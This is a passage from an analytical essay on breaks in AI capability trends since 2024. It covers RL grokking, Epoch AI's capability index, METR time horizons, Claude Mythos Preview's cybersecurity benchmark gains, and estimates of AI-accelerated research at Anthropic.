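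The ProRL result is weaker evidence about pretraining than a result from a pure base model would be, because ProRL started with a model that had already been trained on a larger reasoning model's solutions. That training could have supplied some of the methods that reinforcement learning later made reliable.

The *RL Grokking Recipe* paper (Sun and colleagues, 2025) ran a cleaner test on families of artificial programming problems, including puzzles in an unusual language that the model was unlikely to have seen. The researchers chose families on which the starting model failed every one of its many attempts. A model learns nothing from such problems under ordinary RLVR, so the researchers first rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, and later rewarded only programs that passed them all. The reward for complete solutions stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly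 to almost its maximum.

The paper calls the jump grokking, but it differs from what Power and colleagues described. Their small networks mastered the training problems long before they could solve unseen ones, whereas here the score on the training problems was itself flat before the jump. Steady improvement could produce a flat stretch followed by a jump. Suppose each training step raises the odds of success by 5%. Going from a success rate of 0.01% to 1% takes about 95 steps, during which a chart would look flat. Going from 1% to 50% takes another 94, and reaching 99% takes 94 more. The odds grow at the same rate throughout, but successes become common only late. Researchers would need measurements from the flat stretch, like those Nanda and colleagues had for their network, to find out whether something inside the model reorganised at the jump.

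As with GPT-3's arithmetic, a model that fails every attempt on a test may still have a small chance of succeeding. It may make many thousands of attempts during training, and a few lucky successes are enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Supporters of the scale account can therefore argue that even here RLVR only made rare successes more common.

Taken to its extreme, that reply can't be wrong, because a base model gives some probability to every possible text. But if it gives each token of a 2,000-token solution a probability of 0.9 on average, the chance of producing that exact solution is about 1 in 10⁹¹, which nobody would call already being able to solve the problem. The dispute therefore depends on how much training raises the success rate. "Drawing out" is a good description of a rise from one in a hundred to one in two, but if the base model would have needed more attempts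 than anyone could ever run, training has in practice added an ability.

Transfer to new problems is another way to tell the two apart, and the *RL Grokking Recipe* results on it are mixed. The trained models did well on new problems from the same families and on new combinations of skills they had practised. Training had taught them methods they apparently lacked before, but they did poorly when a problem required a different kind of solution.

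## What the breaks in the capability trend since 2024 show

Most of the experiments on transfer and on fixed loss used small models. Nobody can rerun the history of the leading models while holding one cause fixed, but their scores seem to have departed from an earlier trend twice since 2024. The first break came with reasoning models in late 2024, and the second with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A break can be a jump in level, a change of slope or both, and the three explanations imply different kinds of breaks in different places.

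### Reasoning models and the faster trend

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a break in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The first three were a straight line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a line that could bend once, at whichever date best fit the data. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

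A curve with more adjustable constants nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves on later data. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured the errors in its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward by one model and repeated this. The pair of lines performed best on the first three measures, with the line for reasoning models starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Several of the upward curves also did well on individual measures, so the growth rate remains uncertain. Hindsight also gave the pair of lines some advantage, because the researchers sorted the models into two groups knowing that reasoning models had done well, while a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn the second line.

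A single straight line best predicted scores on WeirdML. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a break.

Epoch AI later measured the slopes on the ECI, using data from September 2026. The best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the non-reasoning line would have reached about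 144. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that gap and the steeper slope for the rest.

METR's time horizons have also grown faster, though perhaps not all at once. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, with public models' horizons reaching up to 27 hours. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold at the seven-month rate. Using Epoch AI's conversion of five ECI points per doubling, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months, so the two measures roughly agree.

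These doubling times come from different sets of tasks, and METR warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included. In the version METR introduced in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had been timed with people, and the rest relied on estimates. But the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes doesn't explain the faster growth, because the best models had passed it by 2025 and growth still sped up.

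### How to tell a jump from a change of slope

For a straight trend with one break at time t₀, the score after the break is

score = a + b × t + J + Δ × (t − t₀)

Here b is the old slope, J is the size of the jump and Δ is the change of slope. A pure jump has Δ = 0, and a pure change of slope has J = 0. A pure jump of size J and a pure slope change of size Δ predict the same score at J/Δ years after the break, so we can't use a model released around then to distinguish them.

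The table compares three invented histories. In the first, scores jump by 5 points and then rise by 6 points a year, as before. In the second, the rate increases from 6 to 14 points a year without a jump in scores. The third has no break. Its rate is 10 points a year at the supposed break and increases steadily, by 4 points a year every year.

| Time since the supposed break | Points gained with a jump | Points gained with a new slope | Points gained with steady acceleration |
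|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 6 months | 8.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 years | 17.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 3 years | 23.0 | 42.0 | 48.0 |

The 90% interval on a leading reasoning model's ECI score typically extends two or three points either way. With only a few record-setting models a year, a forecaster could hardly tell these histories apart in the first year after the supposed break. After two years, the pure jump is clearly wrong, but the new slope and the steady acceleration give the same total. Separating those two takes more time, or good data from before the supposed break, when steady acceleration would already have begun.

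The real data followed much the same pattern. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, within the range of about 127 to 138 that the non-reasoning trend line in Epoch AI's analysis predicted for the next record-setting model. The first score clearly outside the old range was o1's 142.7, three months later. Later scores have ruled out a pure jump. If scores had jumped in September 2024 and then risen at the old rate, the best model of June 2026 would have scored about 148, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

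It is less clear that reasoning models caused the change in slope. The record score among non-reasoning models rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by about 11 points a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4's score is uncertain, and the earlier rate could be as high as 7 points a year. However, an older fit by Epoch AI also dated the ECI's break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The same analysis dated the break in METR's time horizons to October 2024, shortly after that model's release.

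"Reasoning model" is a loose label. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and written reasoning within a few months of one another. Its later analysis counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the slope of 14 also reflects any other improvements developers have made since then.

### Which predictions about reasoning models failed

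OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and late 2025, while capability scores rose much faster than before. This contradicts the view that gains come from better pretraining, which predicts that the capability trend would break only if the pretraining trend did too. Supporters of scale can still argue that total compute explains the gains, but testing that claim requires compute figures for every stage of training.

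A bolder prediction about scaling up reinforcement learning also failed. ryan_greenblatt had thought there was a reasonably compelling case for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but the much bigger training runs did not produce a very large jump.

The domain account predicted faster progress on tasks with checkable answers and little change elsewhere. The three measures that accelerated fit the first prediction, since all are heavy in mathematics and programming. The prediction of little change elsewhere remains mostly untested because few other benchmarks cover a long enough period. WeirdML is the best evidence for it, but it also tests programming. It falls outside the trained domain only if that domain is defined as something like programming with tools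 and many attempts. That definition may well be right, but it would be more convincing if someone had proposed it before seeing the result.

About three quarters of the gain associated with reasoning models built up over the 21 months after they arrived. If their arrival had been one sudden change in what models could do, most of the gain should have come at once. The 4.7-point jump is also weak evidence of an abrupt change inside a model, because OpenAI had changed how it trained and used its models.

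### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to companies in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, scores were rising 1.86 to 4.28 times as fast as before, depending on the choice of breakpoint.

One high score can produce a range that wide. Suppose a company's models have been gaining 8 points a year, and a new one scores 6 points above the trend line. If the analyst puts the break a year before the new model, the extra 6 points add 6 points a year to the slope, and the ratio of the new slope to the old is 14/8, or 1.75. If the analyst puts the break three months before, they add 24 points a year, and the ratio is 32/8, or 4. The data are the same in both cases, and could also reflect a one-time jump with no change in slope.

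Public scores are nearly as sensitive to where the break is placed. Among the record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data, scores rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5 in June 2026. A break at GPT-5 therefore shows almost no acceleration, even though OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall faster by then. With the break at GPT-5 Pro, released two months after GPT-5, the slopes are 12.8 and 18.2 points a year, a ratio of 1.4.

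### A larger model, or a company catching up

Anthropic's trend may have broken because Mythos Preview was simply a bigger model. Leaks had described a new tier of Anthropic models above Opus, which had been the company's largest. If size explains the break, models in the new tier should rise above the old trend while Opus stays on it, at least at first. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and caught up, which would break Anthropic's trend but not the industry's.

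Epoch AI's table has no score for Mythos Preview but includes one for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic uses the name Fable for generally available Mythos-class models with stronger safeguards. The table below compares Anthropic's models with the frontier line for reasoning models on the day each came out.

| Model | Release | ECI | Frontier trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | −4.3 |
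| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 161.5 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 |

Opus 4.7 is the most useful of these, because Anthropic released it only nine days after Glasswing's participants received Mythos Preview. A straight line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 would have reached 157.6 by then, so Opus 4.7 was on the company's old trend or slightly below it. Faster research should have helped both models, so a difference in size more easily explains the contrast with Mythos Preview. dprkay (2026) similarly argues in *dprkay's Shortform* that if better algorithms were behind Mythos Preview, Anthropic must have held back on compute for Opus 4.7.

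The scores also fit the reading that Anthropic was catching up. Its Opus models had been two to four points below the frontier line, and Fable 5 was half a point above it, or about two weeks ahead of trend. Both readings could be true, since a larger model may be how Anthropic caught up. But size can't fully explain why Opus 5 came within a point of Fable 5 only six weeks later. dprkay suggests that by then Anthropic could train Opus on the larger model's outputs, which would explain part of Opus's gain.

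### Cybersecurity and the general index

Mythos Preview was much further ahead of the trend in cybersecurity than on the general index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. An early estimate on the general index, which pooled models from all developers, had put it less than a month ahead.

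Both figures can be right if the model was unusually good at security and close to trend overall. OpenAI's models also seem to have improved quickly at security. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead on the security index, but its general score was 1.5 points below the frontier line. Developers' work in early 2026 improved models' ability to break into software more than their performance on the average benchmark.

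Even within security, the gain was uneven. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw in software from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, but the evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, which had been heavily audited and reportedly already checked by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

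The scoring rules can't easily explain the jump in building exploits. ExploitGym gives credit only if a model runs its own code on the target, so it could hide gradual progress. But Mythos Preview also made a big jump on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for up to 16 steps towards full control. The version tested mattered more than the scoring rules. An early copy of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 on security tasks, and the copy that Glasswing's participants received in April was much stronger. Some commentators had compared GPT-5.5 with the early copy and concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special.

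METR's time horizon could not show how large the overall jump was. METR added the early version in May, along with its warning about horizons above 16 hours. As of August, METR had still not published horizons for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the two most useful comparisons.

### Whether Anthropic's research had sped up

The last explanation of Mythos Preview is that Anthropic had begun to improve its models faster, perhaps because AI was helping with the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

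When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The difference could also arise if Anthropic was catching up with other developers, since that would steepen its trend more than the industry's. But the ratio of 1.4 across all developers still leaves some acceleration to explain.

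METR is confident that the faster progress did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks part of the faster progress came not from more research effort but from reinforcement learning making progress easier.

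dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the data fitted quite well, provided the slope after the jump was also 1.63 times as steep. Delaying the change of slope by ten weeks, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. A jump alone did not fit. With so few models and such wide error bars, dprkay also allows that the whole pattern could be noise.

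Later models make a lasting change of slope more likely. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The reasoning trend fitted to models up to June predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range up to 173.9. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of trend and at the edge of the range. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose at about 27 points a year. METR (2026) also judged Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

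Some of this lead may come from changes to the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but 169 by the time Fable 5.2 came out. If the changes raised Fable 5.2's score by the same amount, it was only about three points above the trend, well inside the range. Bogaart and colleagues also caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

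### Which predictions about Mythos Preview failed

| Account | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A larger model should raise the general score at once | Held: Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 4.8 points, twelve days after it |
| Scale | The slope should not rise unless compute grows faster | Probably failed, if METR is right about compute |
| Domain training | The lead should be largest on targeted tasks | Held: seven months in security, under one overall |
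| Domain training | Models should gain little on other tasks | Not tested well, since the general index includes much mathematics and code |
| Sudden change | The jump should remain when tests give partial credit | Held on ExploitBench |
| Sudden change | After the jump, progress should return to its old rate | Probably failed, given the scores from later in 2026 |

The scale explanation fails when scale means raw compute. If Anthropic found better algorithms, its effective compute may have grown faster even though its hardware did not. But METR's table of evidence lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the material METR could not describe publicly. Without those estimates, explaining the steeper slope by effective compute would be circular.

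The domain account did better here than it had with reasoning models, since the security index and the general index gave such different results for the same model. Later models also kept distinct profiles. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Fable 5.1 trailed it overall but led it in software engineering with 167. But as with Claude's earlier profile, these scores can't reveal an emphasis that both companies share.

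The most informative evidence on sudden change would come from testing the copies of Mythos Preview between the early version and the April one. If exploit-building improved steadily across them, the apparent jump came from comparing models released months apart. If it appeared within a short stretch of training while other skills barely moved, it would be the first good example of an abrupt change in a leading model. Anthropic would also have to say whether it changed the training data or the kind of reinforcement learning then, because either could cause a sudden rise.
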